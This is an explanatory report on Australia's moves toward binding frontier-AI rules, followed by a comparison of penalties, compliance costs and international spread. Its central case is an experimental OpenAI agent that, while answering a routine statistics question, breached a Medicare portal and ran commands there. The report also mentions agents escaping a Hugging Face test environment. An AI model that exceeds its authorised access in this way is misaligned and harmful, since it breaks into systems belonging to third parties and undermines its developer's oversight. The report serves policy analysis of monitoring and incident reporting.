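In September 2024 the government proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. One option was a single law for the whole economy. Two months later a Senate inquiry backed that option and wanted the law to list general-purpose models as high-risk, according to ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft*. The senators' reason, quoted in TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*, was that developers would then face "higher testing, transparency, and accountability requirements".

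The government dropped the guardrails in 2025. It also scrapped a promised expert advisory body after spending almost A$200,000 searching for members (Region, 2026). Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied instead on existing law and voluntary guidance. The plan's main aims were to retrain workers, attract investment in data centres and criminalise abuse such as deepfakes, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025).

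Australia also created an AI Safety Institute. In February 2026, Menegazzi (2026) welcomed the new institute in *Proactive cybersecurity must lead innovation in Australia's AI future*. The government did not reply formally to the Senate until April. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) promised to promote accountability and transparency in international norms while keeping rules compatible for Australian industry.

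Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed policy in mid-July. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) describes a national framework covering copyright, education, the workforce and energy. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* calls this a "major policy pivot" because the government now intended to legislate national standards for AI companies as well as data centres. Hugging Face had not yet disclosed its own breach, so escaped agents can't have been the reason for the change.

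Albanese has given a more political explanation. He said in November that AI companies will lack community support without "social licence". His government wants those companies to build data centres and train models in Australia, but many voters dislike both the companies and their use of electricity. Binding rules may therefore be partly a way to make this investment acceptable to voters. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a government consultation paper released in September, asked for views on AI training and large data centres.

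### The break-in at the Medicare statistics portal

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

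Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from another health agency and failed. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), it turned to Medicare's statistics portal. It found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. The agent ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

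The Hugging Face agents had been taking a hacking test, but this agent broke into a government server while answering an ordinary question about skin medicine. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem just by taking more care with its cybersecurity tests.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched the records of billions of earlier runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. The review also found activity on three other Australian government sites, which seems to have been less serious. On a Victorian health site, for example, the agents used an exposed access key, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information there was meant to be public.

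OpenAI did not email Services Australia until 10 September. It wrote to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Staff saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

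The email also contained a mistake. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. In that statement, OpenAI apologised for the break-in and its handling of it. On 6 October it admitted to a parliamentary hearing that its response had not been good enough.

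### What the law required at the time

Australia already required some organisations to report incidents, but these duties fell mainly on those that had themselves been breached. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must tell the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents, within 12 hours for the most serious. Many businesses must also report a ransom payment within 72 hours.

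None of these duties was designed for a company whose own software had broken into someone else's computer. The privacy duty probably didn't apply to Services Australia either, if the agent saw no personal records. OpenAI therefore appears to have had no clear legal deadline.

Nobody has prosecuted OpenAI, although several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Home affairs minister Tony Burke seemed to accept that there was a gap in the law, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

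### The Rapid Review and the November plan

The government had asked its agencies for a Rapid Review of the incident, led by the Prime Minister's department. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It did not publish the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

A central recommendation of the review is to consider compulsory reporting with time limits. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), this would cover cyber incidents caused by AI agents and "misaligned behaviour", which roughly means an AI system acting against its developer's intentions. The review also recommends exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and weaknesses.

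Its criminal law proposals go further. Agencies are to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the new rules, and a separate "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would presumably not have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm, so the offence would fit the Medicare case better than an ordinary hacking charge. Courts would still have to decide what steps are reasonable for such new technology.

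The government announced its regulatory plan the same day. Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- adapt as the government updates its standards.

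A new regulator would enforce these duties, and companies that break them would face "significant penalties". The AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise and would also carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age. British MPs recommended a similar split between testing and enforcement in the same month.

Developers already have most of these duties in the EU, so Albanese's description of Australia as "a first mover" is somewhat overstated. The reporting rule would go further than California's and perhaps the EU's if it required reports of misaligned behaviour during development, even when nobody was hurt. Such a rule would cover the Medicare case and many less publicised ones.

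### What ministers have not decided

The government has published no definition of a frontier AI company beyond a reference to the most sophisticated models. It could define one by training compute, capability, revenue or some mixture. It has not set a start date or said what counts as a serious risk or a notifiable incident, what "rapidly" means, how large the penalties would be or whether directors would be personally liable.

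The timetable has already slipped. In October, UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reported an earlier government aim to introduce a bill by the end of 2026. Ministers now expect to give more details by then and introduce the legislation in 2027. No draft of the safety duties appears to have been published by early December.

The most detailed proposals come from parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Its early advice, in a letter to the Prime Minister on 12 October, anticipated all six duties. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the committee's final report, which makes 46 recommendations. The committee wants evaluators embedded in the companies with "employee-like access", clear deadlines for reporting and more money for the AI Safety Institute.

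It also proposes extending "limited-use protections", which would encourage candour by barring regulators from penalising a company on the basis of certain information it had to report. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties for what they found. But OpenAI held most of the evidence about what its agent had done. If regulators can't use what a company tells them and can't easily find it out elsewhere, the penalties may rarely apply. The government has accepted the Rapid Review's advice to explore such protections but has not promised any.

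### Would the planned duties have changed the outcome?

The news reached the Prime Minister's office 92 days after the break-in. The dates in the tabled documents divide that time into three parts, and the planned duties would affect each differently.

| Delay | Length | Planned duty most likely to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI documented it | Up to 54 days | Security controls during development |
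| From then until OpenAI's email | At least 29 days | Rapid incident notification |
| From the email until the Prime Minister's office heard | 9 days | None |

A notification rule would have helped most with the second delay. With a 72-hour deadline like New York's, Services Australia would have heard by about 15 August rather than 10 September. The hole in the server would have been closed almost a month sooner, although the agent would still have entered and left eight weeks earlier.

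A reporting deadline would do little about the first delay. If the time limit starts only when a company discovers an incident, the company has little reason to look harder for incidents and may have a reason to avoid looking. The planned duty to maintain security controls could fix this if the law explicitly required companies to monitor agents during training and limit the agents' internet access.

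Some forms of independent evaluation might not have helped. A test before release would have missed this model because OpenAI never intended to release it. An evaluator inside the company could have seen it, though finding one bad run among billions is hard. An expert quoted by Scimex in July, after the Hugging Face breach, said testers have to examine the whole sequence of an agent's actions because a single output or benchmark score can't show the danger. The expert added that the same system may behave very differently with other tools, more time or fewer safeguards.

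The last nine days were the government's own fault. A rule for AI companies would not have made Services Australia read its email faster or pass the news on, nor would it have fixed the portal, which let a stranger run commands without a password. A criminal's agent could have found the same flaw, and the criminal would not have reported it. Defence minister Richard Marles said the review showed that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections", which is hard to reconcile with this episode. In October the government also had to take several websites down for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

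Australia hardly had a voluntary model, so this case does not show that the model failed. Its institute was a few months old, and OpenAI apparently had no agreed contact in government for this kind of emergency. Agreeing in advance on whom to call would have removed most of the nine-day delay, and that requires no law. OpenAI also came forward without a clear legal duty. The case against relying on goodwill is that the company alone decided when to report, whom to tell and how much to check first, and it made all three decisions badly.

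### Can Australia enforce the rules on foreign companies?

The planned duties would apply to companies that want to operate in Australia, so the government's basic threat is to fine them or exclude them from the market. That threat works best against a company with customers and property in the country. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre outside Sydney. This gives Australia more leverage over OpenAI than most middle powers have.

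Ministers hope that training models locally would give the authorities more "access and influence". The parliamentary committee would require companies that train frontier models in Australia to give the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, early access to those models. But a government that is courting investors may hesitate to penalise them, and a company that finds the conditions too strict can train its models elsewhere.

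Australia also depends on the companies it wants to regulate. In June, American export controls briefly cut its researchers and businesses off from the most advanced models. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the committee warned that nobody can predict how long the next interruption will last, and called for A$200 million a year over ten years for high-performance computing. More computers would help Australian scientists but would not give the country a frontier model soon.

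The committee suggests that laboratories that train models abroad meet the evaluation requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Companies would then not have to repeat the same tests in every country, and Australia would not have to send inspectors to California. But the US government could interrupt the arrangement, as Britain found in September.

The reporting rule may be the hardest to enforce. Services Australia apparently did not know that anyone had broken into its portal until OpenAI wrote to it. If OpenAI had said nothing, an Australian regulator with the power to impose very large fines would have had no reason to do so. Better monitoring of government networks would make it riskier for developers to stay silent, and would also help protect against ordinary criminals.

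### How industry and experts have reacted

OpenAI responded to the incident by offering to work with Australia on "practical approaches" to identifying and disclosing such behaviour, rather than by resisting regulation. That offer is easy to make while no definition or deadline has been written. In an article for businesses, Piper Alderman expects a debate over how evaluators can examine a model properly without exposing commercial secrets.

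Ministers argue that scrutiny and growth go together. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that Marles thinks independent assessment would make AI more secure while leaving room for innovation. Burke wants the government to receive reports "immediately" when an AI system goes rogue.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, doubts that the government has the staff for this. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked "Where are those people in the plan?" and wanted clear requirements for anyone who tests high-risk models or investigates serious incidents. Australia's institute will compete for such staff with its British counterpart, the EU's AI Office and AI companies, which can usually pay more.

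## Do binding rules deter companies, hold back development or spread abroad?

Australia has promised "significant penalties" for frontier developers without naming a figure. Penalties under existing laws elsewhere vary widely. For the same serious breach, a large developer could owe up to $600 million in the EU but only about $21,000 in South Korea. Opponents of binding rules say they slow the industry down, while supporters hope that one large market can raise standards everywhere. There is less evidence for either claim than the people making it suggest.

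### The maximum fine for one breach

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover negligently launches a dangerous model without a safeguard that its published safety framework requires before release. This is its first offence.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of yearly turnover | Time the company needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
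| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $21,000) | 0.0001% | 33 seconds |
| UK, Japan, US federal government | No comparable fine | – | – |

The EU figure is the maximum fine. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and hear its side, before fining it. It must also weigh how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

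California's penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), applies to a developer that ignores its own framework, as do the New York and Illinois acts. In New York, later violations can cost $3 million each, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427*, and the amount is the same in Illinois. New York would have to prove 201 violations to reach the EU's maximum. The three penalty sections don't explain how to count violations, so a court might treat one badly protected model as one violation or several.

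Legislators deliberately set these penalties low. New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, and California's SB 53 also started with a higher maximum, $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

In South Korea, the company would not immediately owe even $21,000. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* does not list launching a model without a safeguard as a finable failure, so the company could be fined only if it ignored a correction order from the ministry.

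### Detection and the power to stop sales

If a company considers only money, a fine deters it when the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain from the breach. Suppose skipping the safeguard lets the company launch a new model a month early, and the model brings in a tenth of the company's sales. The early launch is then worth about $167 million in sales, though less in profit. A $600 million fine outweighs this if the company sees at least a 28% chance of paying it, but a $1 million fine doesn't, even if the company is certain to pay.

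The actual EU fine could be far below the ceiling, though critics and supporters of the AI Act both tend to quote the ceiling as if companies would pay it. In July, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault* gives the limit under that law as 10% of worldwide turnover, which for Google's parent company would be more than €30 billion. The fine was therefore less than 3% of the maximum. The same proportion of $600 million is under $18 million, which would not deter the company in this example. One competition case is a poor guide to how the Commission would treat a dangerous model, and a deliberate breach would presumably bring a larger fine.

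In this simple calculation, doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the fine. The EU can impose a large fine, but its safety staff is small and depends heavily on what developers declare. The American states depend on companies' own reports, whistleblowers and, in Illinois from 2028, auditors. Hiring more testers may therefore deter companies more than raising penalties that no one has yet imposed.

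Restricting a model can cost a company more than any of these fines. In June, the US Commerce Department's order kept Anthropic's two best models offline for 18 days. If the example company had to suspend all sales for 18 days, it would lose almost $1 billion in sales, well above the AI Act's maximum fine. The Commission can block a model only in Europe, so if a quarter of the company's sales are there, a block would take about 44 days to cost more than the maximum fine. A restriction can also prevent harm, whereas regulators impose a fine after the breach and possibly after an accident.

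Ordinary lawsuits add some deterrence. Neither the New York act nor the Illinois act gives victims a right to sue under it, but the Illinois act does not limit remedies under other laws. If a breach led to a disaster, compensation claims could be many times the state penalty. A claimant would still have to prove that the developer was responsible, and New York's act expressly allows a developer to argue that someone else was.

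### Compliance costs and delayed products

There is little public data on what frontier developers spend to comply with AI laws. Companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate these costs, and a careful developer would do much of the work anyway, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, one of the few published figures for what such work costs. A developer with $20 billion in annual sales that paid for ten such investigations a year would spend $4 million on access, or 0.02% of its sales. Staff and lawyers would add to this, probably by a lot, but the total would have to be many times larger to have much effect on a company of this size. For a start-up with $10 million in sales, the same $4 million would be 40% of sales, so the effect of a law depends heavily on which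 companies it covers.

Delays could cost large companies more than paperwork does. In the best-known European case of 2026, Apple announced in June that it would withhold Siri AI, its new assistant, from iPhones and iPads in the EU, and gave no date for its arrival (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). The dispute is about the Digital Markets Act, although some people cite it as proof that AI regulation keeps new technology from Europeans. The Act requires Apple to let competing assistants work with its devices, and Apple objected that this would give those assistants nearly unlimited access to users' private data.

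PhoneArena's *Apple says Siri AI will be delayed in the European Union* (2026) reports that Apple still planned to offer the new features to Europeans on its Mac computers, watches and headsets. The AI Act doesn't distinguish between a Mac and an iPhone, which largely rules it out as the cause of the delay.

Apple and the Commission both have an interest in how the public sees the delay. Apple said the Commission had rejected its 18-month plan to launch Siri AI while gradually introducing a safe way for other assistants to connect. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that Apple had simply asked for an exemption, and that the decision not to launch was "Apple's and Apple's only". Europe accounts for almost 27% of Apple's sales, according to PhoneArena, so the company gave up something valuable by waiting, but it also avoided opening its phones to competitors.

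Privacy law is another cause of delay. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reported in July on a study that attributed the slower arrival of large language models in Europe to data protection rules. Weakening the AI Act would leave those rules in place.

China offers a clearer case of AI rules holding back a product. Apple completed the compulsory filing there 21 months after it launched Apple Intelligence in the United States, although it also needed a local partner.

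Delaying sales does not necessarily slow development, since a company can keep training its next model while it waits. OpenAI and Anthropic have released several frontier models since SB 53 took effect in January. They might have released them sooner without the law, but there is no public evidence of this. The mild effects seen so far under current laws are weak evidence of how much the bills in Congress that would regulate training itself might slow development.

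### Do large developers want rules that hurt their rivals?

In September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobbied for regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law. According to Mondaq, he warned that this could be seen as "moat digging", or creating barriers that keep new companies out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked for a narrow exemption so that competitors could coordinate on safety.

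The newsletter AI Central makes a broader version of the charge, arguing that audits and embedded evaluators require lawyers and compliance teams that the largest laboratories can afford, and that open-weight developers can't host evaluators because they have no central organisation. It also complains that the proposed laws would not fix the poor test environment that let OpenAI's agents escape.

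Large companies support some of these laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed Illinois's SB 315, which passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate, according to the Daily Herald. But the bill mostly doesn't cover small competitors. Its main duties and penalties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a company below the compute threshold isn't covered. Schwab and colleagues estimate that Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere fall below that threshold.

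The threshold is high even for large companies. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. That is probably an undercount, because developers often keep their training compute secret.

A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's very large open model might count as a frontier developer in Illinois, because the definition includes the computing power used for the original training as well as for later changes. It would then have the small burden of reporting serious incidents and publishing seven basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and supported languages.

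The criticism applies more strongly to the EU's rules, which have no revenue threshold. Documentation and copyright duties start at about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the American figure. The maximum fine is also proportionally larger for small companies, because it is the *higher* of 3% of turnover and €15 million. A provider with €10 million in annual turnover could in theory owe €15 million, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

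Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all train their open-weight models inside ordinary companies, so AI Central is wrong that such developers have nowhere to put an evaluator. Evaluators could examine a model before its developer publishes the weights, though they can't follow the copies that others download and change. AI Central's point about test environments is fairer, but OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, which would at least help a company notice if a model escaped.

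Ferguson's suspicion is most convincing when applied to the exemption from competition law. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down could protect them from competing with each other, even if every regulation exempted start-ups. The agreement might still be worth having for safety, but a government would need to limit what the companies could discuss and check that they discussed nothing else.

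OpenAI and Anthropic backed a state bill under which a first violation costs a large developer less than half an hour's turnover. They may have supported it simply because it required little of them.

### Private verification instead of licensing

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, rejects both doing nothing and requiring a government licence for each model. He argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the risks of general-purpose AI are too varied for a single licensing body to understand. He also fears that the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on such a body, and that it would have too much power over a technology the whole economy uses.

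Ball would start with national transparency rules like those of California and New York, and more money for government testing of national-security risks. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research would then inspect the largest developers and check their claims about safeguards. These organisations could also answer technical questions from federal officials.

Private verifiers would help with the shortage of experts in government, since they can specialise, one in biological risks and another in AI agents, and can probably offer better pay than a ministry. China's filing system lends some support to Ball's fear of political pressure, because officials mainly use it to control content. The system has handled more than a thousand services, so a government can run such a scheme on a large scale.

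The proposal doesn't cover cases where a verifier finds that a company's claims are true but its safeguards are inadequate. Someone must decide how much risk is acceptable and be able to stop a release, and a private body with no legal powers can't do either. Developers might also choose a lenient verifier, especially if they pay for the verification.

Legislators have tried to deal with this by licensing the verifiers. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal proposal under which the government would license and oversee independent verification organisations, and large frontier developers would hire them to do audits. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Representative Trahan) defines these organisations as ones that hold a federal licence. Virginia has ordered its officials to study whether such a system would work. A government that licenses verifiers still needs some expertise of its own to judge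 whether they are competent, but it would need to assess a handful of organisations rather than every new model.

### Does EU law change AI models elsewhere?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for a kind of market leverage in which companies meet a strict EU rule everywhere because that is cheaper than running two versions. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, often spread this way, because companies rebuilt their data systems to comply and had little reason to run a weaker system alongside them. Anton Leicht doubts that this leverage will work for AI.

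Schwab and colleagues summarise a dispute over whether the EU's AI rules will spread abroad. Christoph (2026) doubts it, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents, giving European customers a full risk assessment and others the minimum their laws require. A second set of documents costs little compared with building the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where EU rules might eventually force changes to the model itself, but only if the EU specifies those rules early enough.

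Iradukunda (2025) had already argued for a stronger effect, in which the EU's Code of Practice becomes the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it. The code's safety measures apply to the model rather than to the products built on it, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

Each argument fits some of the code's duties better than others. Developers have to protect a model's weights wherever they are stored, because a thief can copy them from any data centre. A developer that tests its model for Europe also learns about the model it sells everywhere. The EU requires developers to consider harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which American state laws leave out, so users elsewhere could benefit from those tests too. But incident reports to the AI Office stay in Brussels. Developers can also block dangerous requests with separate filters, which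 they could set differently by country, though a safeguard trained into the model is harder to switch off for one market.

The practical evidence is mixed. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both Californian and EU law, so its paperwork is less fragmented than Christoph's argument suggests. Washington's export order in June had a worldwide effect because the company could not separate foreign users from Americans. Apple could separate its users by region, and withheld Siri AI from European iPhones while planning to launch it elsewhere. The Brussels effect depends on companies wanting the European market enough to change their products, and Apple's choice shows that even a very large market doesn't guarantee that they will.

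Governments can also copy each other's laws. The rules for frontier models in Europe and the American states share core requirements that developers assess and reduce severe risks, and write and publish a safety framework. CSIS attributes the similarity mostly to "coevolution" rather than to EU influence. The same companies and campaign groups lobbied in several places at once, and some experts worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and, after the governor vetoed it, led a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the code's transparency chapter and the report that California commissioned on frontier AI policy.

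CSIS also points out that the first internationally influential text on governing frontier models was an American one, President Biden's order of October 2023. The order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP still appears in all three state laws and in South Korea's act.
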